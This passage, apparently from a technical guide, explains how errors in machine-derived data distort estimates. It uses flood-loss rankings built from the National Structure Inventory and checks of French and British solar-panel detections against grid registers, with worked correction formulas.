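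Gordon and colleagues then re-examined a study that had linked small-scale gold mining to deforestation across Africa. No suitable reference data existed, so annotators inspected historical images of 2,000 points. The original satellite data gave an estimated effect of 0.0018 on the yearly chance that a patch of land loses its forest. Prediction-powered inference reduced the estimate to 0.0008, with an interval from −0.0070 to 0.0083. Predictions from the adversarial model, corrected in the same way, gave an estimate of 0.0007 and an interval about a sixth narrower, from −0.0049 to 0.0080.

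Without that second correction, the adversarial model gave 0.0001, with a standard error so small that it seemed to rule out the original result. But that standard error left out the uncertainty from training on only 2,000 points. Gordon and colleagues recommend using the two methods together. Both corrected intervals include both zero and the original estimate, so 2,000 labelled points across a continent were too few to show whether the mining destroys forest.

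## Tracing building errors into flood-protection priorities

An analyst can use a sample of checked places to correct a total or a regression slope. Flood agencies often need to rank neighbourhoods instead, because they have money to protect only some of them. Raising every neighbourhood's figure by the same percentage does not change the ranking, so its accuracy depends on which buildings are wrong and where they are.

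In the United States, the studies behind such rankings often start from the National Structure Inventory. The Army Corps of Engineers first developed it to estimate the consequences of dam failures, and it now maps structures in all fifty states as points. Each point has estimates of the structure's use, value, floor area, number of storeys, foundation, and population by day and by night. Some states publish their part of the inventory as a separate map layer. Nebraska DWEE's *Structures*, from the state's environment department, contains about 930,000 buildings from the Corps' inventory.

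### How a building gets its position

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *National Structure Inventory (NSI)* (2019) documents how the team produced the 2019 version:

1. The team took homes from commercial land-parcel records and businesses from a commercial directory. Each structure started at the middle of its parcel or at the business's address.
2. Software looked inside the parcel for building footprints drawn by Microsoft's model and moved the structure onto one. It filled the largest footprint first, and placed schools before businesses and businesses before homes. When the footprints ran out, it stacked the remaining structures on those already in use.
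3. It drew each building's foundation type (slab, pier, basement and so on) at random, using shares set for that kind of census block. The foundation's height followed from its type and from whether the block predated the federal flood-insurance programme.
4. It read the ground elevation at the point from a national elevation grid.
5. It multiplied floor area by a cost per square foot, then took off 1% for each year of age up to 20 years.

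The records therefore determined how many buildings a parcel had, and the building model affected only their locations. If the model missed a house or mistook a shipping container for one, the count stayed the same, but the house could be recorded in the wrong place. On a farm with a 120-square-metre house and a 400-square-metre barn, the rule would assign the residents to the barn even if the model had drawn both buildings perfectly.

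A missed footprint could also cause a building to be misclassified. The software assumed that homes at the same location were flats. If a parcel had two separate houses and the model drew only one, both records went to that footprint and were treated as a two-family building, whose flood damage is estimated with a different curve.

The 2022 version has more sources. *National Structure Inventory* (Lutz and Ryan, 2022) lists national datasets of schools, hospitals, nursing homes and mobile homes alongside the parcel and business data. Building footprints now come from Microsoft, Map Building Layer and USA Structures, FEMA's own machine-made inventory. Some counties' parcel records give the actual foundation type, but many do not, and each type is still assigned a single national height. FEMA's new flood-loss software uses the 2022 version, although the software's documentation draws on pre-release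 material for a 2025 version.

### From a point on the map to a loss in dollars

FEMA's *Inland Consequences Methodology* describes the calculation. Software reads the flood depth at the building's point from a map of the modelled flood. If the point is dry, the loss is zero. Otherwise

depth in the building = flood depth at the point − height of the first floor above the ground

loss = building value × share damaged at that depth

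The share of a building's value that a flood destroys comes from a depth-damage curve, which gives the percentage lost at each depth. The software chooses a curve based on the building's use, material, number of storeys and foundation, and on the flood's speed and duration. FEMA's *Inventory Methodology* fills gaps in the inventory with defaults, so a structure with no recorded attributes beyond its value is treated as a one-storey wooden family house on a slab, one foot above the ground.

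In a hypothetical example, a parcel slopes down to a creek. A $200,000 house stands at the top, just outside the flooded area. A larger workshop stands nine metres downhill, where the water is three feet deep, and the inventory mistakenly places the house there. The example assumes that water at floor level destroys 10% of a building's value and that each additional foot destroys another 10%.

| | True position | Position in the inventory |
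|---|---|---|
| Flood depth at the point | 0 ft | 3 ft |
| Height of the first floor | 1 ft | 1 ft |
| Depth in the building | none | 2 ft |
| Share damaged | 0% | 30% |
| Loss | $0 | $60,000 |

The rest of the record, including the building's use, value and floor area, can be correct. FEMA's *Building Inventory Validation Flags Technical Approach* describes automatic warnings for suspicious records, such as a building with more than five times the usual floor area for its type, or a basement in a zone exposed to coastal waves. None of those checks would flag this house. FEMA treats the flags as advice and leaves the records unchanged.

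A finished basement can be damaged while the water is still below the first floor, so moving a building's point from just outside the flood to just inside it can add a large loss. Estimated losses also depend on the assumed first-floor height. FEMA recently cut its default for houses with basements from four feet to two, to match the Corps' 2025 material. In three feet of water, the first floor of a house that relies on the default is now modeled as a foot below the water instead of a foot above it.

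Planners usually want the average loss per year, which combines floods of different rarity. The software multiplies the average loss between two neighbouring flood sizes by the difference in their yearly probabilities, then adds up the results. FEMA's example is a $12.2 million industrial building near Seattle that stays dry in the 200-year flood (one with a yearly chance of 1 in 200) and loses $1.9 million in the 500-year flood. Its average loss is $8,019 a year. Suppose a misplaced point put the same building slightly lower, so that the 200-year flood also caused $1 million of damage. Even with the losses in the rarer floods left as they were, the yearly figure would rise by

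$500,000 × 0.003 + $500,000 × 0.005 = $4,000

which is an increase of 50%.

### Which errors come from the building model

Only some of the inventory's errors come from machine-drawn footprints.

| Error | Source | Does it average out over a census tract? |
|---|---|---|
| Point moved because the model missed, merged or invented a footprint | Building model | Only if the shifts are as often uphill as downhill |
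| House placed on a larger barn or workshop | Placement rule | Not if the outbuildings tend to stand lower |
| Point at the middle of a parcel or at a business's postal address | Land and business records | Not where parcels all slope towards a river |
| Wrong use or value | Records and cost tables | Often not, because one county's records share the same faults |
| Wrong foundation type | Random assignment | Mostly |
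| Wrong floor height | One national value for each type | No |

Random assignment does limited harm as long as nobody relies on individual records. Suppose 30% of the homes in a hypothetical tract have basements. A random draw gets the share about right but labels only 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the homes correctly. These errors cancel over the whole tract, but not among the 100 riverside homes that flood if builders there avoided basements. If only five of those homes have basements, the draw will still assign basements to about 30.

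*Data Screening and Synthesis to Develop High-Resolution Building Inventories* compared different ways of compiling a building inventory for one city and found that the choice of sources changed the result substantially. The differences clustered in particular places and building types, and this kind of clustering distorts a ranking of flood-protection priorities.

### Rankings with a cut-off

In this invented city, five tracts compete for money that will cover two of them. Damage is in millions of dollars.

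| Tract | True expected damage | Estimate from the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 11 |
| D | 6 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

The total is exactly right, so a finance ministry would have no reason to object to it. But the money goes to A and C instead of A and B, because the errors in B and C, which cancel in the total, add up when the two are compared.

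How often this happens depends on how close the tracts are. If each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with standard deviation s, and the true gap between two tracts is g, then

chance that the estimates put them in the wrong order = Φ(−g ÷ (s × √2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With s at $2 million, tracts B and C, which are $1 million apart, swap places 36% of the time. A and E, $9 million apart, do so less than once in a thousand. Mistakes therefore gather around the cut-off, and an agency with a limited budget for checking should start with the tracts just above and just below it.

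Height errors that average to zero can bias the total too, because damage cannot fall below zero. Suppose the inventory puts a floor one foot above the flood, so the estimated damage is zero. If the real floor is equally likely to be two feet higher or two feet lower than recorded, the damage is either 0% or, on the curve used above, 20%, for an average of 10%.

*UNSAFE* (Pollack, Doss-Gollin and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that accounts for uncertainty about buildings when estimating flood damage. Instead of using one value each for a home's storeys, foundation type and replacement cost, it draws many plausible values from distributions based on census-tract statistics and calculates the damage for each set. In a small part of Philadelphia, the average damage was higher than the standard estimate, and the gap seemed to grow as the team added houses. The team cautions that without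 records of actual flood damage, nobody can tell whether the range of results is well calibrated.

### One-fifth of Philadelphia's tracts

*Unrefined National Building Inventories Can Mislead Risk Assessments And Decisions* (Pollack, Benedict and colleagues, 2025) estimated flood damage across Philadelphia for a set of flood scenarios, once with the national inventory as downloaded and once with detailed, high-quality local building data. It ranked the census tracts by damage each time, since officials commonly use such rankings to set priorities for federal disaster funding. With the unrefined national inventory, about one-fifth of the tracts generally got the wrong priority status.

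The seriousness of that figure depends on the length of the priority list. If both rankings fill the same number of places, every tract that wrongly gets in pushes another one out. When a share m of all tracts has the wrong status and the list holds a share p of them,

share of the list that is wrong = m ÷ (2 × p)

If m is one-fifth and the list covers half the city, a fifth of the places on the list go to the wrong tracts. That share rises to a third if the list covers 30% of the city, and to 100% if it covers 10%.

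Fairly simple refinements, such as correcting the buildings' locations, gave every tract the right status in all but one of the flood scenarios. This is consistent with how damage is calculated. Errors in foundation type raise some homes' damage estimates and lower others, so they largely cancel within a tract, but a location error can wrongly place a whole row of houses inside or outside the flooded area.

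The study does not show how much of the error came from machine-drawn footprints. A point can be in the wrong place because a footprint was missing, the software chose the wrong footprint, or the parcel record was poor. Correcting the location fixes the error in all three cases without identifying its cause. To find out how much came from footprints, an agency would have to sample misplaced buildings and look up the cause of each one.

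Philadelphia has good local data, which many towns lack, and one city is a narrow basis for a national rule. The study also compares two estimates, so it shows how far the national inventory departs from better data, but not how well either would have predicted the damage in a real flood. James Doss-Gollin, an engineer at Rice University and co-author of the study, said in January 2026 that nobody can yet accurately estimate future flood risk for every property in even a single city (Doss-Gollin Lab's *James Quoted in WSJ Article on Flood Risk Scores* (2026)). Estimates of how often extreme floods occur rest on short records and imperfect models, and correct building locations would not improve them.

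### What the Corps tells its users

The Corps has never claimed that the inventory is accurate for each building. In its 2019 documentation, it calls the base data "not an exact representation of reality" and says county totals should be right on average but individual records may be wrong. It intends the data for decisions that compare needs across the country, and tells anyone doing a regional study to review them first. Lutz and Ryan suggest spot checks of foundation heights for rough analyses and recommend surveys before investment decisions.

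There is a good argument for keeping the national file uniform, even though its assumptions are crude. If only some cities replaced their entries with precise local data, a national ranking would partly reflect which cities had done so. The Corps likewise says that uneven regional assumptions can bias a national assessment. This argument doesn't apply to a ranking within one city, where the same local data cover every tract, so the Philadelphia findings and the Corps' advice are compatible. Two members of the inventory's team, William Lehman and Nicholas Lutz, are among the Philadelphia study's co-authors.

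The disagreement is about how people use the inventory. Pollack and colleagues say that nearly all users leave it unrefined. Recent studies differ in how accurate they need the data to be for individual buildings. *DELUGE* (2026), a model that predicts daily damage from heavy-rain floods, uses the share of buildings with basements in each grid cell and the average, minimum and spread of first-floor elevation. Using the shares and averages is reasonable because the data are right on average, but the minimum depends on a single building, which may be in the wrong place. Ewis and Nofal (2026) use the inventory's attributes to assign a damage curve to each building, for any community in the country, so a randomly drawn foundation type is a real weakness. Commercial flood-loss estimates, such as UrbanFootprint's *Coastal Flood Loss Methodology*, use the same inventory.

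Some users also have better data than others. FEMA's *Building Inventories Technical Implementation* describes an enhanced internal version that fixes several known faults and uses parcel records to refine foundation types. The public version has no parcel fields, so a city and a federal agency can both use the 2022 inventory but assign different foundation types to the same house.

Local corrections do not necessarily reach the national inventory. In January 2023 the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers had no procedure for adding attributes that users had verified, and its staff advised study teams to update their own copies (*National Structure Inventory*, 2023). The Corps' survey tool lets a team measure a sample of buildings and apply the results to similar ones it hasn't visited, which can correct an average floor height.

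### Earthquakes and tsunamis in an Oregon town

Sanderson and Cox (2023), in *Comparison of national and local building inventories for damage and loss modeling*, tested the same inventory for two other hazards, earthquakes and tsunamis, in Seaside, Oregon, a coastal town of about 7,100 people. They compared the 2022 inventory with the county tax assessor's records from 2012, which earlier researchers had spot-checked with street images and a field survey.

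The national inventory listed 4,651 buildings and the local one listed 4,679. Their building counts had a correlation of 0.999 across census tracts but only 0.448 across individual land parcels, so a planner deciding which parcels to buy out would have had poor data.

The national inventory consistently gave lower building values and fewer storeys than the tax records. For disasters that occur on average every 100 to 10,000 years, simulations using the inventory predicted slightly more physical damage but smaller total dollar losses, because the lower building values outweighed the extra damage. The difference in losses was especially large for the events that contributed most to the town's economic risk.

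Part of the gap in values may not be error, because the national figure is the cost of rebuilding minus depreciation, whereas the local one is the assessor's appraisal, raised by 24% for inflation since 2012. The two lists are also not fully independent, because Sanderson and Cox took the local floor areas from Microsoft's footprints. The result for locations is firmer, and it is relevant to floods because the depth of a river flood, like that of a tsunami, changes over short distances.

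### Measuring floor heights from street images

Even after a building's position is corrected, the height of its first floor is still missing, because an image from above cannot show it. The reliable source is an elevation certificate, for which a licensed surveyor, engineer or architect measures the building, but few homes have one. Hampton Roads Planning District Commission's *A Regional Approach to Applying First Floor Elevation Data* describes how a coastal region of Virginia filled the gaps. The region used certificates and surveys where they existed, then estimates from a statistical model, then counts of front steps, and national default heights only as a last resort.

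In that study, estimated building losses more than doubled when the planners assumed a sea level 1.5 feet higher. Setting every floor 1.5 feet too low in the inventory would have a similar effect, though probably a smaller one, because a higher sea also reaches more buildings.

A newer approach measures floor heights from street photographs. *Property-Level Flood Risk Assessment Using AI-Enabled Street-View Lowest Floor Elevation Extraction* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 12,241 homes in 18 areas of Texas. A model finds the bottom of the front door and the edge of the road in a Google Street View panorama, and software calculates the floor's elevation and its height above the street. For homes without a usable picture, a second model predicts the height from 16 features, including terrain, drainage and location. The study then combined the heights with a map of the 100-year flood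 and the Corps' damage curves.

Panoramas existed for 73.4% of the homes, and the method measured 49.0% of them directly. The rest depended on the second model, which the team dropped in five areas because it predicted too poorly. In the 13 areas where they kept it, it explained between 16% and 97% of the variation in height. At 16%, a prediction is little better than the average height of nearby homes.

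An earlier test of the street-image method, on 483 homes in one Houston neighbourhood, found an average error of 0.19 metres, or about 0.6 feet. On the invented curve used above, that error equals 6% of a building's value, or about $12,000 on the $200,000 house. Whether the method beats a national default depends on how much real floor heights vary. It should help most where slab houses stand next to raised ones, and least on an estate where every house has the same foundation. The method is more likely to miss homes where trees or long driveways hide the front door, and homes on rural roads, which Street View covers poorly. A county that used only the measured homes would therefore have much better data on its towns than on its countryside.

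Before it pays for surveys, an agency can test whether the remaining uncertainty changes its priorities. *NORA* (2026), a paper about an AI research agent for spatial data, includes such a test for parcels in southern New Jersey. The agent calculates each parcel's flood damage twice, once from the median of its floor-height estimates and once as the average of the damage at the lowest and highest estimates. It then compares the 50 highest-priority parcels under each method. It also checks which parcels the street images tend to miss, by footprint size and by distance from the zone exposed to waves. According to the paper, the spread of the estimates is not a proper confidence interval, because no surveyed heights were available to check it against. Even so, parcels that appear on only one of the two lists are good ones to survey first.

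## Reconciling detected solar panels with the grid's register

Planners often have two lists of solar panels: the grid company's register of reported systems and a model's detections in aerial photographs. The register gives each system's installed capacity but omits unreported systems. The model can detect those but can only estimate their capacity. Comparing the lists shows more than either does alone, provided the analyst knows which errors belong to which list.

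### Why grid operators need the total

A grid operator must balance supply and demand at every moment. Large solar farms send it live meter readings, but rooftop systems usually don't, so when the sun comes out, the operator sees only that a town is drawing less power. According to *Remote Sensing-Based Estimation of Rooftop Photovoltaic Power Production* (2024), the French operator had no readings, live or delayed, for 661,241 systems in September 2023. Their combined capacity was 3.7 gigawatts, about as much as four of the country's smaller nuclear reactors.

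Operators fill the gap with a multiplication:

estimated output = yield × installed capacity

Yield is the power each installed kilowatt is producing at that moment. The operator measures it on a sample of systems that do report. If the sample is producing 0.6 kilowatts per installed kilowatt and the country has 10 gigawatts of panels, the estimate is 6 gigawatts. *Measuring the uncertainty associated with estimating national photovoltaic electricity generation* (Huxley, 2021) reviewed 27 monitoring services covering 20 countries and found that all of them work this way.

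A variant calculates the yield from the weather. The 2024 French paper uses a standard formula:

output = capacity × (sunlight on the panel ÷ 1,000) × (1 − 0.002 × (panel temperature − 25))

The formula takes sunlight in watts per square metre and temperature in degrees Celsius. A 4-kilowatt system with panels at 45 °C, in sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, produces 4 × 0.8 × 0.96 ≈ 3.1 kilowatts. The formula also needs the panels' tilt and direction, which a model can estimate from images. But output is proportional to capacity, so if the register understates capacity by 10%, the output estimate will also be 10% too low.

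Huxley measured both sources of error for PV_Live, the service that the University of Sheffield runs for Great Britain. The yield was accurate to about ±1% as long as the sample had at least 6,000 systems. The national capacity figure was accurate only to ±5%. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.1%

A perfect yield measurement would therefore have reduced the uncertainty only from 5.1% to 5.0%. Huxley arrived at the ±5% by simulating the national total 1,000 times, allowing for unreported systems, mistyped capacities, later alterations and removals, and equipment that was out of service. The simulation linked the chance that a household had never registered for Britain's solar subsidy to the rate on offer at the time, which makes sense because households have less reason to register when the subsidy is low.

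### What 5% means in Britain now

Solar output in Britain passed 15 gigawatts on an April afternoon in 2026, a record, according to Young's *Solar's growing role in Britain* (2026). A 5% error would be 0.75 gigawatts, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 14.25 to 15.75 gigawatts. The possible error in capacity is larger. Carbon Brief's *UK solar power hits record high over summer 2026* (2026) gives the University of Sheffield's estimate of installed capacity as nearly 24 gigawatts, and 5% of that is about 1.2 gigawatts. The panels were producing about 63% of their rated power that afternoon, so a 1.2-gigawatt error in capacity corresponds to a 0.75-gigawatt error in output.

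This assumes that Huxley's ±5% still holds, which is uncertain. The official total was 22.8 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, according to pv magazine's *UK solar capacity hits 22.8 GW as market prepares for plug-in launch* (2026). Sheffield's figure from early September is about 1.2 gigawatts higher. The country had added just over 2 gigawatts in the previous year, so two months of new panels would explain only about a third of a gigawatt of the difference. Some of the rest may arise because Huxley counts the rating of the panels themselves, while other sources may record the often lower rating of the inverter, the device that converts a panel's current for the mains.

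The official figures also change in large steps. pv magazine's *UK added at least 2.5 GW solar in 2025, revised data reveals* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the government added 1.5 gigawatts to its total, an increase of about 7.5%, after identifying operational sites missing from its data. The added installations were above 25 megawatts, and a register that can omit sites of that size can also omit rooftop panels. Sheffield Solar may already have had these sites in its data, because it does not depend on one register. Its *History* lists four sources, including a commercial database, the planning database and the subsidy records, which the group cross-checks to remove duplicates.

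Small systems are a growing part of the problem. Systems of 10 kilowatts or less made up 6.3 gigawatts of the British total in February 2026, up from 5.4 a year earlier (pv magazine's *UK solar deployment hits 22 GW as more large projects commissioned* (2026)). Medium-sized systems may be the worst recorded. Spry, a government statistician, suspected in *Review of solar PV capacity publications* (2022) that records were missing for some unsubsidised commercial systems between 50 kilowatts and 1 megawatt, which are too small to attract much notice and had no payment to claim.

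### From photograph to kilowatts

France has gone furthest in checking its register against images. DeepPVMapper, developed at the engineering school Mines Paris and at RTE, the national grid operator, looks for panels in aerial photographs of the whole country at 20 centimetres per pixel. Models generally can't find panels once pixels are larger than about 30 centimetres, so the 50-centimetre images that Google used for buildings would be too coarse.

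DeepPVMapper's *The Pipeline* describes four steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

1. **Classify.** The software cuts the photographs into tiles, and a neural network picks out those likely to contain panels. In Normandy it often mistakes the metal roofs of farm buildings for panels, and in Paris false detections are very common. Later steps examine only the selected tiles, so a system missed here is lost for good.
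2. **Outline.** A second network draws the edge of the panels in each selected tile. If the outline includes a strip of dark roof, the area and everything calculated from it come out too large.
3. **Match to buildings.** The software discards panels that are not on a building in the national map, then merges detections on the same roof. This removes greenhouses and ponds, but also real panels on a house that the map lacks. It does nothing about metal barns, which are buildings.
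4. **Convert area to kilowatts.** The software estimates the tilt from typical values for the region and size of system, and divides the area by a fixed number of square metres per kilowatt.

In the last step, the pipeline converts panel area to capacity, assuming 6.3 square metres of panel per kilowatt. A tilted panel looks smaller from directly above, so the equivalent figure for mapped area is 5.5. An array that covers 22 square metres on the map therefore counts as 4 kilowatts. The ratio comes from a volunteer database that leans towards older, less efficient systems, so it probably underestimates the capacity of new panels.

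A model that does well in the laboratory can still produce a much less accurate list after these steps. In France, the model alone had a recall of 0.84, but the finished list had a recall of 0.61. Anyone correcting a solar total has to measure the errors in the finished list, because the developer's test score covers only the model.

### Comparing the list with the register

In one of the first comparisons, Mines Paris and RTE's *DeepPVMapper* reports that the pipeline found over 500,000 systems and that its results correlated strongly with RTE's register in suburban areas. Gaps persisted in rural areas, which the developers attribute to omissions or errors in the register. A strong correlation shows that both lists have more systems in the same places, but not that their totals match. It would have been just as strong if the model had missed a third of the panels everywhere.

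Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues (2026), in *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, therefore measured the model's errors in each of 93 areas, mostly single départements. They restricted the audit to systems of up to 36 kilowatts, which make up 99% of French solar connections. For precision, reviewers checked 18,023 detections. For recall, the team collected 13,847 systems known from other sources, mainly OpenStreetMap, and looked up how many the pipeline had found. The correction is then

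corrected capacity = detected capacity × precision ÷ recall

which reverses the relation between listed and true counts given at the start. If the pipeline detects 10 megawatts in a département with 80% precision and 60% recall, the corrected figure is 13.3 megawatts. This works for capacity only if the missed systems and the false ones are, on average, as large as the real ones it found. The team tested this. Missed systems passed, but false detections turned out somewhat larger than real panels, probably because barn roofs are big.

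The formula for the margin of error shows where the checking effort should go. If P is precision, R is recall, and n_P and n_R are the numbers of checks behind each, the 95% margin is about

± 1.96 × √((1 − P) ÷ (P × n_P) + (1 − R) ÷ (R × n_R))

With the national values of 0.82 and 0.61, and the median of 120 checks for precision and 89 for recall, the formula gives ±19%. Recall accounts for four-fifths of the variance. An agency that wanted ±10% for one area would need, for example, 500 checks of detections and 300 independently known systems. Kasmi and colleagues achieved a somewhat narrower median of ±16% because they put extra effort into the weakest départements and used some information from the other départements in estimating each one.

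The raw list contained 589,623 systems with a total capacity of 2.90 gigawatts. Correction raised the estimate to 822,981 systems and 4.03 gigawatts, with a 99% interval of 3.96 to 4.11 gigawatts. The corrected capacity was 3.3% higher than the register's 3.90 gigawatts.

Two choices made this agreement possible. The first was to match the dates, as in the building tests. The photographs date from 2022 to 2025, so the team cut off the register in each municipality on the day of its photograph, which removed about one of the register's 4.89 gigawatts. Moving the cut-off three months earlier would have put the detected capacity 8.5% above the register, and moving it three months later would have put it 3.1% below.

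The second is the conversion from area. Dividing by 5.0 square metres per kilowatt instead of 5.5 would raise the corrected total to 4.43 gigawatts, and dividing by 6.0 would lower it to 3.69, below the register's total. In the areas where the two lists already agreed, the register implied a figure of 5.63, which would shrink the gap to about 1%. Kasmi and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether the national register is too high or too low.

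The narrow interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. An earlier run described on the project's website corrected 451,883 detections to 528,199 systems and 2.69 gigawatts, with a 99% interval from 2.64 to 2.76 gigawatts. The two intervals are far apart. New panels explain part of the difference, but the correction factor also rose from 1.17 to 1.40. The intervals account for random variation in the checked samples, but not for changes in the photographs, the filters or the method of measuring recall.

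### Where the register falls short

The register and the detection-based estimates differ much more locally than nationally. The register fell below the estimate's 99% interval in 25 of the 93 areas, by 228 megawatts in all, and above it in eight, by 99 megawatts. When the team weighted detections by size to allow for large false detections, the register was still below the interval in 18 of the 25, with 172 megawatts missing. The worst case was Corse-du-Sud, in southern Corsica, where the register held 39% of the estimated capacity.

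One cause appears to be administrative. A single company distributes electricity to over 90% of French municipalities, and small local distributors, some of them older than the 1946 nationalisation, serve the rest. Kasmi and colleagues compared the ratio of registered to detected capacity in municipalities served by the two kinds of distributor within the same département. They fitted

log(registered ÷ detected) = β × (1 if a local distributor, 0 if not) + a constant for each département

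and found β = −0.538. Since e^−0.538 is about 0.58, municipalities with a local distributor had 42% less of their detected capacity on the register. The model's own errors are unlikely to explain this. The correction for precision and recall is the same throughout a département, so it drops out of the comparison, and the two groups had similar detected capacity once the département was taken into account.

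Infrequent reporting does not seem to fully explain the gap either. Small distributors report to RTE twice a year instead of monthly, but some large ones that report monthly had no better coverage. The team suspects that records get lost between the distributors' computer systems and RTE's. It estimates that such losses account for 77 of the 172 missing megawatts. It found no explanation for the other 95.

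Kasmi and a co-author work or have worked for RTE, so the audit is partly RTE checking its own records. The result was unflattering to RTE, which makes it more credible, but outsiders can't repeat the whole analysis because the register's municipal figures are confidential.

To protect privacy, the public version of the register also leaves out the small systems of any municipality that has fewer than ten, so a municipality that shows none may have up to nine. This removes 14,019 municipalities. An analyst who added up the published municipal figures would find 32 areas with missing capacity, but only eight remain when the hidden systems are included, as they are in the published totals for each département.

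Most disagreements between a solar map and a register fall into one of these groups:

| What happens | Source of the error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports the system | Register | Register too low |
| The record is lost between distributor and national operator | Register | Register too low |
| The owner removes the panels but the entry stays | Register | Register too high |
| Privacy rules hide small villages | Public copy of the register | Too low locally, right for the département |
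| A metal roof or solar water heater passes for panels | Model | Map too high |
| The system covers less than about 11 square metres | Model | Map too low |
| Panels are more efficient than the conversion assumes | Model | Map too low |
| The owner installs panels after the photograph | Dates | Register looks too high |
| The panels are real but off the grid or disconnected | Definitions | Register looks too low |

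In the last two rows, both lists are correct. A panel that powers an off-grid cabin should appear on a map of panels but not in a register of grid connections.

### Estimating what both lists miss

If an agency can match individual entries, it can also estimate how many systems appear on neither list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district's register has 800 systems, the model has detected 700, and 600 are on both lists. Together, the lists contain 800 + 700 − 600 = 900 different systems.

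The register includes 600 of the 700 detected systems, or 86%. If it does equally well with the systems the model missed, its 800 entries are 86% of the total:

total = 800 × 700 ÷ 600 ≈ 933

About 33 systems are therefore missing from both lists. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of the next catch has marks. The formula for the standard error is

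√(800 × 700 × 200 × 100 ÷ 600³) ≈ 7

where 200 and 100 are the numbers found only on the register and only by the model. The 95% interval is roughly 919 to 947. It looks precise, but it takes for granted that the lists are free of false entries, that every match is right, and that being on one list doesn't affect a system's chance of being on the other.

False entries raise the estimate by more than their own number. If 50 of the 700 detections were barn roofs, the total would be 800 × 650 ÷ 600 = 867 instead of 933. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If wrong addresses hid 30 of the true pairs, the overlap would be 570 and the estimate 982. Matching too loosely lowers it. When *OpenPVMapper* (Kasmi, 2026) checked known systems against a French database, it counted any detection within 30 metres as the same system. That is sensible for farms, but in a terrace of six-metre-wide houses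 it could pair a household's panels with those of a neighbour five doors away.

The independence assumption is the hardest to defend. In another hypothetical district, half of the 1,000 systems are in town, where both lists are fairly complete, and half are in the countryside, where both miss many systems.

| | True number | Registered | Detected | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 500 | 450 | 400 | 360 | 500 |
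| Countryside | 500 | 250 | 200 | 100 | 500 |
| Whole district | 1,000 | 700 | 600 | 460 | 913 |

The lists are independent within each half, but across the whole district a system on one list is more likely to be on the other, so the estimate is 87 too low. Calculating each half separately removes the error. If the model's two percentages had been swapped, so that it did well in the countryside and badly in town, the overlap would have been 380 and the district's estimate 1,105, which is too high.

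Dividing the district helps only if the analyst knows what the lists have in common. Both probably miss very small systems. Plug-in panels, which a household can hang on a balcony and connect to a socket, are now on sale in Britain, and Young reports that Germans bought nearly half a million sets last year. Most would fall below DeepPVMapper's minimum of 11 square metres, and their owners may never notify anyone. No calculation based on the overlap can account for a kind of system that neither list includes. Training the detection model on the register's entries also links the lists, because the model learns to find systems like those already in the register.

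RTE's register records only the municipality of a small system, so Kasmi and colleagues couldn't match detected systems to it one by one. Their recall check is a form of capture–recapture, with OpenStreetMap and systems found by hand on the photographs as the other list. People looking at a photograph tend to overlook the same shaded or blurred panels as a model does, so the measured recall is probably too high and the corrected capacity too low. Random inspections on the ground would avoid this problem, and an agency that can afford them could use the results to correct the map's total by prediction-powered inference.

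For a list of individual sites, agreement between sources is a useful sign that an entry is real. Kasmi's OpenPVMapper merges DeepPVMapper's detections with those of a second French model and OpenStreetMap into 1,135,850 entries. Reviewers found that 96.9% of sampled entries with two sources were real, against 71.5% of those with one. The second figure is too high because reviewers did not sample single-source entries in proportion to each source's share. Only about 45% of entries that came from DeepPVMapper alone were real, and these make up a third of the database. Weighting each source by its share gives about 61% for single-source entries, which fits the estimate of 74.5% for the whole database.

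As with some of the building lists, errors in the merged database offset each other, so its total looks more accurate than its individual entries. For systems under 36 kilowatts, it lists 4.93 gigawatts, or 98% of the capacity France's main distributor had connected by mid-2025. But if a quarter of the entries are false and of average size, the real systems amount to only about 3.7 gigawatts, or 73%. A planner estimating a total should use the corrected figure, and one writing to owners should start with the 430,940 entries that have at least two sources.

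### Finding panels from power flows

Panels also leave traces in the electricity flowing through the network. On a sunny day the flow into a neighbourhood drops by an amount that depends on the capacity installed there. Sheffield Solar worked with Britain's grid operator on a method that estimates capacity from metered demand and modelled yield. In its simplest form,

flow into the neighbourhood = consumption − capacity × yield

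In an invented example, a local line carries 650 kilowatts at noon on an overcast Tuesday, when the yield is 0.1, and 400 kilowatts at noon on a sunny one, when it is 0.6. If people use the same amount of electricity on both days, the capacity is

(650 − 400) ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 500 kilowatts

If the register shows 380, about 120 kilowatts are unreported.

This method measures working, connected panels of any size, including plug-in sets too small for the photographs, and it doesn't count water heaters, barn roofs or abandoned panels. But it doesn't show which houses have the panels, and weather affects consumption too. If air conditioning added 50 kilowatts on the sunny Tuesday, the panels supplied 50 more than the flow suggests, and their capacity is 600 kilowatts instead of 500. Using many days with similar temperatures reduces this error. Home batteries cause another, because they store solar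 power at noon that would otherwise have reduced the flow.

The photographs, the power flow measurements and the register have errors for different reasons, so they can be used to check one another. Where the photographs and the power flow both show more capacity than the register, the register is probably wrong. Where only the photographs do, someone should check whether metal roofs were mistaken for panels before concluding that owners failed to register their installations.

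### What the error does to the grid

**Demand forecasts.** Forecasters learn from past demand, which they reconstruct by adding estimated solar output to the metered flow. If the solar estimate is too low, consumption appears to dip whenever the sun shines. Huxley concluded that the state of the capacity registers was limiting national demand forecasts in Britain. A steady error does less harm than a changing one. If the register has always missed 5% of capacity, a forecasting model can learn to give solar slightly more weight. It can't correct the error this way when the pace of unreported installations suddenly increases, as it might after a rise in electricity prices.

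**Minimum demand.** Some power stations can't switch off for a few hours and restart, so on sunny holidays the operator needs to know how much demand solar will leave for them. Suppose consumption is 25 gigawatts and estimated solar output is 15, leaving 10. If real solar output is 5% higher, only 9.25 gigawatts are left. The 5% error in solar output causes a 7.5% error in remaining demand, and that error grows as solar's share rises. In the evening the extra 0.75 gigawatts of solar also disappears, so the operator has to replace more power than it planned for. Young reports that a unit of electricity is worth twice as much at that time as at two in the afternoon.

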